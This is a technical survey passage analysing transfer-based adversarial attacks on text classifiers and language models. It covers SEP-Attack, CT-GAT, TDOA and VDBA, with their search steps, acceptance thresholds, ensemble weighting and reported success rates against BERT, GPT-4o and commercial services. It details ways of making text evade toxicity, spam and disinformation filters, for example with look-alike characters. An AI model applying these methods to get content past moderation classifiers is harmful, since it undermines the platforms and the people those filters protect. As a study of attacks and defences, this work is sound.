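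Other defences randomise the text instead of the network. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, make 25 copies of each text and replace 60% of the eligible words (80% for IMDB) in each copy with random synonyms. They add up the classifier's logits over the copies. If the resulting label differs from the classifier's label for the original text, they treat the text as adversarial and use the new label.

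In one example, TextFooler made a convolutional network label a story about web browsers "World" with 54.2% confidence. The random copies restored the correct label, "Sci/Tech", with a combined confidence of 93.6%. Over a sample of AG News articles, the method raised the network's accuracy on TextFooler's examples from 24.8% to 86.0%.

Accuracy was still 85.0% when TextFooler could query the whole defence while building its examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness makes it harder for the attack to find good substitutions. But each answer combines 25 copies, so much of the random variation should cancel out. The averaging itself may protect the classifier by making the label depend less on any exact combination of words.

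An attacker could use similar random copies as an acceptance test, keeping an example only if the source model still mislabels most of its copies. This test would need only labels, so hard-label attacks could use it in place of a confidence threshold. However, the result wouldn't depend only on the margin, because a random synonym can also replace the word that fooled the model.

Any transfer test on a randomised target needs a definition of success. If a text has a 20% chance of fooling the target each time, a majority vote over repeated runs will usually count it as a failure. But an attacker who can send it five times has a 67% chance of fooling the target at least once. That may be enough against a spam filter, but an attack on a system that combines several runs would need an example that fools the target more consistently.

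*SHIELD* (2020) replaces a trained classifier's last layer with several prediction heads, called experts, and combines their outputs using weights that depend on the text and are partly random. This increased the robustness of several kinds of classifier by 15% to 70% across 14 black-box attacks.

Suppose three heads give an altered text margins of 1.0, −0.6 and 0.2. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the combined margin is 0.52 and the classifier is wrong, but with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it is −0.12 and the classifier is right. An attack could accept the text after the wrong answer, and the text could then fail on the next query. With two labels and positive weights that add up to one, the classifier would misclassify any text that all three heads misclassify, whatever the weights. Building examples on several source models, as *SEP-Attack* (2026) does, might produce such texts more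 often.

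## SEP-Attack: several source models and no stop at the flip

SEP-Attack builds its examples on four source models, which gives some evidence of whether a substitution exploits a weakness that other models share or a peculiarity of one model. A single source model can't provide that evidence. The attack keeps changing words up to a fixed limit, whether or not any model's label has flipped. Its success rate reaches 99% against models not used in the search, though it sends each target up to ten versions of a text.

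### Agreement between source models

The idea that agreement predicts transfer comes from attacks on images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, suggested that a picture that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They chose 100 pictures that five image classifiers all labelled correctly. They then built adversarial examples on four of the classifiers and tested them on the fifth, which labelled at most 6% correctly. When they built examples on only one classifier, the others labelled between 5% and 39% correctly, even though these examples distorted the pictures more.

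Their attack worked on the average of the four models' probabilities, so it didn't force every model to be wrong. When they aimed for one particular wrong label, the source models chose it for 63% to 99% of the pictures, and the fifth model chose it for 11% to 46%. With a single source model, the intended label had transferred at most 4% of the time.

An acceptance test can demand agreement more directly. If $m_n$ is the margin on source model $n$, an attack could require any of these:

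- **every model is wrong:** $\min_n m_n > 0$;
- **enough models are wrong:** at least $q$ of the margins are positive;
- **the models are wrong on average:** $\sum_n w_n m_n > 0$, with weights $w_n$.

*Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems* (Kwon and Lee, 2022) adapts TextFooler to produce texts that fool several models at once. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against an unseen model 71.64% of the time. Examples built on a convolutional network, an LSTM or BERT alone succeeded 19.01%, 24.29% and 44.96% of the time, respectively. As with any stricter test, part of this gain may come from a longer search and part from filtering out texts that resist the attack.

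A vote among models counts a low-confidence flip as much as a high-confidence one. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* gives three altered versions of a negative financial text that each fooled two models. BERT classified them as positive with 75% to 90% confidence, but ELECTRA, another pre-trained model, did so with only 50.3% to 52.7%. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified all three correctly.

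A simple calculation shows what agreement can achieve by filtering alone. Suppose a text's margin on model $n$ is $c + e_n$, where $c$ is an effect that all models share and $e_n$ is specific to one model. Suppose also that $c$ and every $e_n$ are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero. Model $n$ is wrong when $e_n > -c$, and $-c$ is simply another draw from that distribution. So $k$ source models and the target are all wrong only if $-c$ is the lowest of $k+2$ draws, which has probability $1/(k+2)$. The chance that the $k$ source models are all wrong is $1/(k+1)$, and therefore

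$$P(\text{target wrong} \mid k \text{ source models wrong}) = \frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

The transfer rate rises from 67% with one source model to 83% with four. But the share of candidates that pass falls from 50% to 20%, so the number out of 100 that both pass and fool the target falls from 33 to 17. Overfitting to the source models would make their agreement less informative than the formula suggests.

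Agreement among source models is also stronger evidence of transfer when the models differ. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* derives a bound on transfer error that tightens as the attacker uses more source models and more diverse ones. It also finds a trade-off between the diversity of the models and the strength of the attack against them. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021), which deals with rewriting texts to hide who wrote them, attributes the benefit of several source models to a greater likelihood that they share decision boundaries with the target.

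### How SEP-Attack searches

*SEP-Attack* comes from a team that includes several of HQA-Attack's creators. Its search tries to raise a weighted sum of the source models' probability margins:

$$M_w(x') = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \left( \max_{k \neq y} p_{n,k}(x') - p_{n,y}(x') \right)$$

Here $p_{n,k}$ is the probability that source model $n$ gives label $k$, and each weight $w_n$ lies between 0 and 1. (The paper writes the same quantity with the opposite sign and lowers it.) A probability margin can't exceed 1, so a model with unusually large logits can't dominate the sum, as it can in the ensembles of Yuan and colleagues. Once one model is nearly certain of a wrong label, the search can raise the sum much further only through the other models.

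The attacker doesn't know which source model most resembles the target, so SEP-Attack runs the search with four different sets of weights. It first generates many random sets, each a vector with one weight per model, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $W$. It then uses a determinantal point process, a method that recommendation systems use to select varied items. The probability of choosing a subset $E$ of the vectors is proportional to

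$$\det(K_E), \qquad K = W W^{\top}$$

where $K_E$ keeps only the rows and columns of $K$ that belong to $E$. For two vectors, this determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram they span, which is small when they point in similar directions. With two source models, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a determinant of 0.01, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 0.64, so the second pair is 64 times as likely. With four source models, the determinant is zero for any five vectors, so four is the most this method can select.

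For each set of weights, the attack repeats three steps ten times:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records the weighted margin. Words whose deletion leaves a higher margin tend to come first in the order of replacement.
2. It goes through the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in that order, giving each the synonym that produces the highest weighted margin. It stops when the change to the text reaches 0.20.
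3. It puts original words back one at a time, always choosing the one whose return leaves the highest weighted margin, until the change falls below 0.15.

The paper describes these limits only as a distance, but its examples are consistent with limits on the share of words changed. In the IMDB example, 7 of 48 words differ, or 14.6%. The attack would therefore reach four substitutions in an 18-word film review and end with two, while in a 215-word review it would reach 43 and end with 32.

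SEP-Attack restores the words that contribute least to the margin, whereas HQA-Attack restores words to recover the original meaning. Changing more words than the limit allows and then restoring some also lets SEP-Attack correct poor choices, because a word that seemed important at first may matter little after 20 other words have changed.

The attack never checks for a label flip, so the search ends only when it reaches the limit on changes. A finished candidate may leave all four source models confidently wrong, or it may fool none of them. Fooling none is more likely with short texts, where two substitutions may not be enough.

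### Ranking candidates by their neighbours

The search produces about 40 candidates per text, and the attack sends the target only the ten that it ranks highest. It scores each candidate by how well slight variations of it work. For a text of $L$ words, it picks $\lceil 0.02L \rceil$ of the changed positions at random. At each one, it replaces the substitute with the synonym that is closest in meaning, which gives one neighbour per position. The score is

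$$\tau(x') = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n(b)$$

where $B$ is the set of neighbours and $m_n(b)$ is the probability margin of neighbour $b$ on source model $n$. All models now have equal weight.

Suppose the text is a 120-word review, so each candidate has three neighbours. These are invented margins for candidate A:

| Text | ALBERT | RoBERTa | LSTM | TextCNN | Average |
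|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A itself | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Neighbour 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Neighbour 2 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Neighbour 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Candidate A's score is the average of its neighbours' margins, (0.65 + 0.05 + 0.40) / 3, or about 0.37, and excludes its own average margin of 0.80. If candidate B has an average margin of 0.60 but its neighbours have 0.55, 0.50 and 0.60, it scores 0.55 and ranks above A. Candidate C might be as stable as B but barely misclassified. With neighbours at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.12, it would score 0.09 and rank last.

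Texts of up to 50 words get only one neighbour, so the ranking depends partly on chance. Candidate A would score 0.65, 0.05 or 0.40 depending on which neighbour is drawn, and would rank above B one time in three.

### Results on held-out models

The SEP-Attack experiments used five classifiers (BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network called TextCNN) and 500 test texts from each of four datasets. When one classifier was the target, the other four served as source models. The experiments compared SEP-Attack with HAWR, the word-replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues, and with Kwon and Lee's version of TextFooler. Each of these three attacks could send the target ten texts. Six other attacks could query the target up to 100 times per text, and the last column gives the best result among those six in each case. BBA learns to predict the target's scores, and TextBugger starts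 with the most important sentences.

| Dataset, target | SEP-Attack | HAWR | TextFooler on an ensemble | Best attack with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, BERT | 70.2% | 38.0% | 19.1% | 63.1% (LeapAttack) |
| MR, LSTM | 78.5% | 49.5% | 26.2% | 76.1% (TextFooler) |
| MR, TextCNN | 75.9% | 45.6% | 22.2% | 71.9% (BBA) |
| AG News, BERT | 58.8% | 22.4% | 12.7% | 40.5% (BBA) |
| AG News, LSTM | 63.2% | 23.5% | 6.4% | 50.7% (TextBugger) |
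| AG News, TextCNN | 63.7% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 49.2% (BBA) |
| Yelp, BERT | 93.0% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 45.9% (TextBugger) |
| Yelp, LSTM | 93.6% | 52.8% | 30.0% | 61.4% (BBA) |
| Yelp, TextCNN | 82.9% | 52.7% | 27.0% | 62.0% (TextBugger) |
| IMDB, BERT | 99.1% | 25.9% | 37.4% | 45.4% (BBA) |
| IMDB, LSTM | 99.5% | 65.7% | 46.5% | 61.6% (BBA) |
| IMDB, TextCNN | 98.8% | 57.7% | 53.0% | 56.9% (BBA) |

SEP-Attack had the highest success rate in all twelve cases. The results in the last column reflect the 100-query limit more than the attacks themselves. TextFooler normally needs one query per word just to rank the words, so on an average IMDB review it would use up its queries before replacing any words. It fooled BERT on 7.1% of IMDB reviews here, but it fools BERT on most of them when there is no limit.

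Kwon and Lee's attack did much worse on film reviews than in their own experiment. Different models, a tighter limit on changes, and the table's denominator could all explain this. The denominator includes every text that the target classified correctly before the attack, even texts for which an attack found no example that fooled its source models.

The team also attacked two commercial sentiment services with 100 Yelp reviews. Against Google Cloud, SEP-Attack succeeded on 75.3%, compared with 37.1% for the next best attack, HQA-Attack. Against Alibaba Cloud, it succeeded on 64.1%, compared with 59.8% for LeapAttack. The Alibaba percentages fit 59 and 55 successes out of 92 reviews, so that lead could easily be chance. HAWR and TextFooler on an ensemble were below 20% against both services.

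The table below gives the results for three language models, none of them recent when the paper appeared in 2026.

| Target | AG News: SEP-Attack | AG News: HAWR | Yelp: SEP-Attack | Yelp: HAWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 38.7% | 18.8% | 65.0% | 12.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 41.6% | 20.4% | 72.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 15.6% | 64.4% | 14.5% |

These models classified only 75% to 82% of ordinary AG News articles correctly, compared with about 90% or more for the five trained classifiers, so they were probably given instructions rather than trained on the dataset. If so, coincidences in the training data, which explained much of the transfer in Yuan and colleagues' study, can't explain as much here. HAWR, which depends on such coincidences, did far worse on Yelp against the language models than against BERT.

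Finally, the team attacked two defended versions of BERT, one trained on examples from HotFlip and the other using SHIELD, which combines several prediction heads with partly random weights. SEP-Attack fooled the HotFlip-trained model on 33.3% of AG News articles and 85.4% of IMDB reviews. Against SHIELD, the rates were 47.1% and 97.9%, fairly close to the 58.8% and 99.1% for ordinary BERT.

But some of the successes against SHIELD may be due to its randomness. HQA-Attack's success rate on AG News was higher against SHIELD (41.6%) than against ordinary BERT (33.0%), although a defence should lower it. SEP-Attack has ten chances per text to succeed through this randomness.

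### What ten attempts are worth

The ten attempts also raise the success rate against ordinary targets, as the extra draws did for GBDA. If the ten texts succeeded independently, an 11.4% chance of each one fooling BERT would be enough to produce the 70.2% success rate on MR.

But the texts share many substitutions, so the rate for a single text should be well above 11%. The paper plots success for smaller numbers of attempts and describes five as still highly effective, but it doesn't report the rate for one attempt.

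HAWR and TextFooler on an ensemble had the same allowance, but they may not have been able to use it. *SEP-Attack* criticises TextFooler for making only one pass over a text. If TextFooler produced one example per text and SEP-Attack chose from 40, part of the gap between 19.1% and 70.2% comes from SEP-Attack having more examples to try.

### Flat regions

The ranking by neighbours borrows an explanation of transfer from work on images. An attack looks for inputs where the source models' loss (how wrong they are about the correct label) is high. If the loss is high only in a narrow region, a slightly different target model may not have a high loss there, but a broad region of high loss will probably overlap with one on the target.

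Several image experiments support this. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, found that seeking flat regions improved transfer, though they acknowledged having no theory of why. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) ranked nine attacks by transfer and by how much the loss varied around their examples. The rank correlations were −0.92 for one source model and −1 for another, so attacks with less variation generally transferred better. But the attacks also differed in many other ways, so flatness may not be the cause.

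When an attack uses several source models, flatness may be only one of the factors that affect transfer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the source models' own nearest optima should also lie close together. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested an attack with and without its flatness term and found that the term helped when the attack used a diverse set of source models.

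Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, dispute that flatness guarantees transfer. They derive an upper limit on how much the loss can change between the source and the target, which depends on how differently the two models treat the original input and on the slope and curvature of the source's loss landscape at the example. A small slope alone isn't enough, because the curvature can still vary. The function $\sin(x^2)$ has zero slope at $x = 0$ and $x \approx 1.25$, but its curvature is 2 at the first point and about 6.3 at the second. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also warns that some examples look flat but still overfit to the source model.

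This objection applies less to SEP-Attack. It measures an example's neighbours, so it would detect a sharp peak even where the slope at the top is zero. Fan and colleagues' attack also measures points around the example. Its examples, built on one convolutional network, fooled a vision transformer 93.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for RAP, an earlier attack that searches for flat regions.

On text, however, the ranking barely helped. SEP-Attack fooled BERT on 58.4% of AG News articles without it and 58.8% with it, a difference of about two articles. When the team varied the number of neighbours widely, success stayed between 58.2% and 58.8% on AG News and between 92.7% and 93.0% on Yelp, so having only one neighbour for short texts doesn't seem to be the reason.

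On Yelp, the ranking probably adds 0.3 points, from 92.7% without it to 93.0% with it. The ablation table gives 99.1% for the full attack, but the main results and both parameter tests give 93.0%. The 99.1% is probably a mistake, since it matches the main result for IMDB.

These results weaken the flat-region explanation of SEP-Attack's success, but they don't show that flatness is irrelevant to text. The ranking only decides which ten of 40 related candidates to send, and if all 40 are about equally flat, the choice hardly matters. Replacing a word with a synonym can also be a large change for a classifier, so these neighbours may be much further from the candidate than the neighbours in image experiments, which differ by tiny pixel changes. The score also reflects how high the candidate's own margin is, so isolating flatness would require comparing this ranking with one based on that margin.

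### What might explain the success

The choice of weights seems to matter a little more than the ranking. Replacing the deliberately diverse weights with random ones lowered success against BERT from 58.8% to 57.3% on AG News and from 93.0% to 89.7% on Yelp, if 93.0% is the correct starting figure.

Going past the limit on changes had a larger effect. The table shows SEP-Attack's success against BERT when the second step stopped at different points. The finished texts always had to meet the limit of 0.15.

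| Change reached before restoration | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 50.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.200 | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| 0.225 | 59.6% | 94.2% |

Moving from 0.175 to 0.200 added 8.6 points on AG News without allowing more changes in the finished text. The longer search probably found word combinations that raised the source models' margins further, which would fit with larger margins helping transfer. It may also have made the ten candidates more varied. The paper doesn't report the margins, so we can't tell how much each effect contributed.

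No experiment in *SEP-Attack* tests what happens if the search stops at a flip, and the appendix contains only dataset descriptions and sample texts. TextFooler on an ensemble does stop at a flip, but it also ranks words differently, never restores them and may offer fewer candidates. HAWR continues past the flip, and it beat TextFooler on an ensemble in eleven of the twelve cases but did far worse than SEP-Attack. Continuing past the flip therefore can't be enough by itself to match SEP-Attack if the attack chooses words by general rules rather than by their effect on the particular text.

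The pattern across datasets hints more strongly that changes made after the flip account for much of SEP-Attack's transfer. When Jin and colleagues let TextFooler stop at the first flip, its examples transferred very poorly on long IMDB reviews, but SEP-Attack did best on those reviews. Its 15% limit allows about 32 substitutions in an average IMDB review, while TextFooler needed only about 13 to fool BERT, so SEP-Attack can keep changing words long after a source model's label flips. In an 18-word review from MR, the limit allows only two substitutions, and there SEP-Attack's lead over the attacks with 100 queries was small.

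To test this directly, researchers could save each text at the first flip and again at the end, then try both versions on the same target. People would also have to check whether the original labels still fit the changed texts, and SEP-Attack reports no such check. One published example changes "good performances" to "adequate performances" and "personal circumstances" to "personal screenplays". With 32 such changes in a review, a target model may fail because little of the praise is left or because the text no longer makes sense.

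## CT-GAT and recent attacks built with little or no access to the target

SEP-Attack's source models were trained on the same tasks, with the same labels, as the classifiers it attacked. Many attackers would have no such models. They might have models for a different task, or the texts they want to alter but no labels for them. A label flip on the source model would then differ from the change they want to cause in the target. For example, a sentiment model's output changing from "positive" to "negative" is weak evidence that a spam filter will let the text through.

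### CT-GAT: learning from other attacks' successes

Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *CT-GAT*, trained a text generator on pairs of original texts and altered versions that had already fooled a classifier. The pairs come from TCAB, a public collection of attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. It covers three hate-speech datasets and three sentiment datasets, and its attacks range from TextFooler's synonym swaps to misspellings. The generator is a fine-tuned version of BART, a pre-trained model that learned to restore damaged text. Training maximises

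$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i}, x)$$

where $x$ is the original text and $u_i$ is the $i$-th token of the altered one.

The acceptance test affects the attack only through the generator's training data. Every altered text in that data fooled some model, but the attack doesn't check the generator's own output on any source model. It generates many versions of a text and sends them to the target until one changes the label, without using the target's answers to adjust later versions.

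The table shows results against BERT models fine-tuned on ten datasets. The last column gives the best result among the other attacks that Lv and colleagues ran with access only to labels. ROCKET inserts many repeated words and letters.

| Dataset and task | CT-GAT success | Average queries | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, toxic content | 99.3% | 39.0 | 97.0% (ROCKET) |
| CGFake, disinformation | 99.2% | 6.4 | 97.2% (ROCKET) |
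| EDENCE, sensitive information | 88.0% | 19.1 | 90.3% (BERT-Attack) |
| FAS, sensitive information | 86.8% | 26.9 | 92.4% (BERT-Attack) |
| Jigsaw2018, toxic content | 75.2% | 34.9 | 64.2% (ROCKET) |
| Amazon-LB, disinformation | 56.2% | 54.5 | 43.0% (BERT-Attack) |
| SATNews, misinformation | 39.0% | 69.6 | 30.6% (BERT-Attack) |
| SpamAssassin, spam | 14.8% | 59.4 | 2.2% (BERT-Attack) |
| LUN, misinformation | 10.0% | 92.7 | 7.2% (ROCKET) |
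| Enron, spam | 4.2% | 38.8 | 6.5% (ROCKET) |

The rates vary widely, but the other attacks also did poorly on the same datasets. None exceeded 8% on LUN or Enron, so those two targets seem hard to fool with any of these methods. The low rate on Enron may also reflect fewer tries. If the averages include failed texts, each failure on Enron used at most about 40 queries on average, compared with about 103 on LUN.

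The 99.3% result on Founta is weak evidence of transfer between tasks, because half of the training datasets also contained hate speech. CGFake is better evidence because the training data included no disinformation task, although BERT-Attack and ROCKET also fooled that target easily. Like GBDA's results with a thousand draws, these two figures don't measure how often a single text transfers.

Spelling tricks account for much of the attack's success on some datasets. When Lv and colleagues trained the generator only on word-level attacks, its success rate fell from 99.2% to 69.3% on CGFake and from 10.0% to 1.9% on LUN. Many of the tricks replace a letter with a similar-looking one from another alphabet. People can usually still read the word, but BERT probably splits it into unfamiliar pieces. Human reviewers checked 40 pairs from each of two datasets and found that the original label still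 applied to 83.5% of the Founta examples and 96.5% of the FAS examples.

Adding sentiment data to the three hate-speech datasets raised the word-only generator's success on all three test sets by 1.0 to 5.2 points, so some changes seem to work for both tasks. But more data did not always help. On a set of tweets, a generator trained only on Hatebase, one of the three hate-speech datasets, succeeded 85.5% of the time, and adding the other two cut this to 46.8%.

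Similarity to the target's data may therefore matter more than variety. For each classifier, Lv and colleagues listed the 20% of words that most affected its confidence. They then measured the overlap between lists, which is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.52 between the classifiers trained on the tweets and on Hatebase, but 0.27 between those trained on the tweets and on Founta. Random lists would have an overlap of 0.125.

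### When the source model has coarser labels

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, considered targets whose answers don't fit a fixed list. Some classifiers give one text several labels. A language model asked to choose between "joy", "love" and four other emotions may answer "happy", which isn't on the list. To get a source model with a fixed set of labels, their attack, TDOA, invents broader ones:

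1. It sends 50 texts to the target and records the labels.
2. It converts each text and its labels into vectors and joins them together.
3. It sorts the joined vectors into three clusters, which become the coarse labels.
4. It trains a source model to predict a text's cluster.

Ideally, every label the target uses would fall under exactly one coarse label. Suppose "joy" and "love" are both positive, and "anger" and "sadness" are both negative. If an altered text really has moved from positive to negative, the target can no longer label it "joy". The reverse doesn't hold, because a change from "joy" to "love" is an error on the target but not a flip on the source. When labels nest this way, a coarse flip is a stricter test than an ordinary flip.

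The label "surprise" doesn't fit neatly into this grouping, because a surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant. In Wang and colleagues' example, the target labels a text "disappointment", "annoyance", "remorse" and "surprise", and clustering puts the text in the negative group. The attack then alters the text until the source model no longer classifies it as negative. The target can still assign the label "surprise", one of its original labels, so the source model's classification can change without the target making a new mistake.

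For targets that give several labels, Wang and colleagues measure success as the average share of original labels that disappear:

$$\text{LI-ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|Y_i \cap Y'_i|}{|Y_i|}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the set of labels for text $i$ before the attack and $Y'_i$ is the set afterwards. If the attack removes all of the example's four labels except "surprise", it counts as 75% successful on that text. An LI-ASR of 40% could therefore mean that 40% of the texts lost every label, or that every text lost 40% of its labels.

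### Aiming for the farthest label

To push texts further from their original labels, the attack chooses the coarse label whose average text vector is least similar to the text. It then ranks each word $w$ by how much deleting it raises the probability of this farthest label:

$$\mathrm{PS}_w = P(y^{\text{far}} \mid x_{\setminus w}) - P(y^{\text{far}} \mid x)$$

Starting with the highest-ranked word, it inserts whichever synonym raises that probability most.

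This seems to make the acceptance test stricter, but it changes only the step rule. The search ends as soon as the source model predicts *any* other coarse label, or when the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.94. Suppose a text is negative and the farthest label is positive. These are invented probabilities:

| Text | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word, synonym A | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | not chosen |
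| First word, synonym B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | chosen, search continues |
| Second word, best synonym | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.37 | search ends |

An attack that lowered the original label's probability would have chosen synonym A and stopped. Aiming for "positive" makes the search continue and leaves the text further from "negative", even though it ends at "neutral". A stricter acceptance test would have required "positive" to be the top label. The similarity limit makes the test looser, because the attack sends a text that reaches the limit to the target even if the source model's label never changed.

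Wang and colleagues ran the attack with and without aiming for the farthest label. Their sentence about the results is unclear about which figures belong to which version, but the higher ones match the full attack's main results. If the higher figures are the full attack's, aiming for the farthest label raised average success against language models from 37.1% to 45.5%, and LI-ASR from 33.8% to 40.7%. The 45.5% average covers only one of the two datasets, Emotion. The average over both is 43.5%, so the gain may be 6.4 points instead of 8.5.

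The ablation shows that a different step rule can improve transfer under the same stopping rule. Average similarity to the original text also fell from 0.978 to 0.969, so the improvement could be due to the direction of the changes, their size, or both.

Another ablation is more relevant to acceptance tests. Average LI-ASR fell by about 26 points when Wang and colleagues replaced the coarse source model with one trained on the same emotion dataset as the target, even though this change should have favoured transfer. Success fell by about 23 points when Claude was the source model for attacks on GPT models.

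One possible reason is that the search ends too early when the source model has finer labels. Changing the predicted label from "joy" to "love" would count as success, while with the coarse model the text would have to leave the positive group. Average similarity rose by 0.01 with the replacement models, which fits a shorter search. But the models also differ in their training, and the coarse one was trained on the target's answers.

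The coarse model works surprisingly well. Training on 50 texts in batches of 32 for three passes gives its 12-layer network only six updates. If the network started without pre-training, it could hardly have learned what separates the clusters.

### What counts as fooling a language model

The main targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Both were prompted to choose a label, without training on the dataset. SST5 consists of film-review sentences with five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". CE Attack, the strongest alternative in these tests, queries the target repeatedly.

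| Target and dataset | TDOA, one version | TDOA, five versions | CE Attack (average queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8% | 63.7% | 58.0% (16.9) |
| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3% | 75.2% | 60.3% (15.2) |
| GPT-4o, SST5 | 32.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% (12.1) |
| GPT-4.1, SST5 | 50.8% | 80.7% | 66.8% (16.2) |

The first column is the fairest measure of transfer, although its count of one query per text excludes the 50 texts that the target labelled beforehand. The results in the second column benefit from extra attempts, as SEP-Attack's did.

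Wang and colleagues count any change in the label a language model gives as a successful attack. A change from "positive" to "very positive" therefore counts as much as a change to "very negative", and a change from "joy" to "happy" would also count. Many sentences lie close to the border between neighbouring SST5 labels, so even a harmless rewording could change the model's label. The experiment would need a control group of texts reworded with random synonyms that keep the meaning, to separate such changes from the attack's effect.

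In a test of defences, GPT-4o paraphrased each text before classification, and TDOA's success against GPT-4.1 on SST5 fell only from 50.8% to 44.3%. A paraphrase should undo an attack that relies on exact wording, so many of the remaining successes may reflect changed meaning or an unstable choice between neighbouring labels. On Emotion, where the labels are more distinct, paraphrasing cut success against GPT-4o from 40.8% to 21.4%.

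### Source models from unlabelled texts

An earlier attack by some of the same researchers sends the target nothing until the examples are finished. This victim-data attack, VDBA (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*), starts with only the texts the attacker wants to alter. It sorts them into two clusters and trains a source model to tell the clusters apart. It then splits each cluster in two and trains another model on each split. Three rounds should give seven source models (1 + 2 + 4), though the paper mentions eight.

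VDBA runs five existing attacks, including HotFlip and particle swarm optimisation, on every source model. With eight models, that gives 40 candidates per text. A candidate passes if its similarity to the original is at least 0.85 and if

$$p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x') \geq 0.35$$

where $\hat y$ is the source model's original label. This rule is meant to reject narrow flips such as a fall from 0.52 to 0.47. But it sets a minimum for the change in probability instead of the final confidence, so its strictness depends on where the text started. The table shows what it requires when there are two labels.

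| Original label's probability before | Must fall to | Wrong label's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.17 | at least 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | at least 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | at least 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | at least 0.40 |

The rule is hard to meet when the source model's initial confidence is low. If that confidence is at least 85%, any label flip passes, however narrow. At 95%, a candidate can pass without changing the label, though this may be rare because the five attacks normally aim for a flip.

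VDBA then scores each passing candidate by adding three times the fall in probability to the similarity score, and chooses the highest. A candidate with a fall of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.88 scores 3.28, while one with 0.50 and 0.98 scores 2.48. TextFooler would prefer the second if both flipped the label, because it chooses by similarity. VDBA's scoring rule may therefore contribute more to confident mistakes than its acceptance test does. The ablations in the main text vary the number of clusters, rounds and attacks, but not the 0.35 threshold.

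VDBA chooses one finished text for each original, so extra attempts on the target don't inflate its results. It fooled DistilBERT on 52.1% of SST5 texts and 43.2% of Emotion texts, and RoBERTa on 45.0% and 42.1%. The best rival attack with up to 35 queries per text fooled DistilBERT on 46.1% of SST5 texts and 40.6% of Emotion texts.

These rates depend surprisingly little on how much the source models could learn. With only five texts to cluster, VDBA still fooled DistilBERT on 45.3% of SST5 texts. A classifier can hardly learn where sentiment changes from five texts, so the attack may owe much of its success to substantial changes in texts that are hard for the target to classify. Average similarity fell from 0.950 to 0.903, which suggests that the attack altered the texts more when it had less data.

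### The target's own labels

Wang and colleagues also attacked SST5 texts on RoBERTa models trained on different datasets:

| Target's training data | Number of labels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TREC6, types of question | 6 | 19.4% |
| Financial PhraseBank, sentiment | 3 | 33.8% |
| SST5, sentiment | 5 | 45.0% |
| GoEmotions, emotions | 28 | 85.7% |

Among the three sentiment and emotion models, VDBA succeeds more often against those with more labels. A small shift in tone may change the answer of a model that must distinguish 28 emotions but not that of a three-label model. VDBA succeeded less often against the question classifier than against the SST5 model, even though the question classifier has more labels, perhaps because the changes were aimed at features that have little effect on its answers. VDBA makes its examples without using the target, so a different acceptance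 test can't explain these differences. The models' training texts also differ, so the number of labels may not be the whole reason.

Success rates were lower against language models. VDBA fooled GPT-4o on 35.4% of SST5 texts and 27.7% of Emotion texts, compared with 20.2% and 16.2% for CT-GAT. VDBA's rates were 36.9% and 29.3% against GPT-4o mini (July 2024), and 46.0% and 36.4% against Alibaba's Qwen2 (June 2024).

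TDOA's single version did better against GPT-4o on Emotion (40.8%) but slightly worse on SST5 (32.0%). Learning the target's labels for 50 texts therefore gave no clear advantage, though the two attacks differ in many other ways. All these targets, and the Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 models that SEP-Attack fooled, are old as of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for current models.

### TF-Attack: an outside ranking and a noisy test

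Even a source model with the right labels can rank the importance of words differently from the target model. In *TF-Attack*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Li and colleagues who created BERT-Attack, ran BERT-Attack's word ranking on BERT and on a LLaMA model. For the same sentence, a few words stood out in BERT's importance scores, while LLaMA's scores barely differed from word to word. The team argues that examples transfer poorly because the attack follows one model's ranking.

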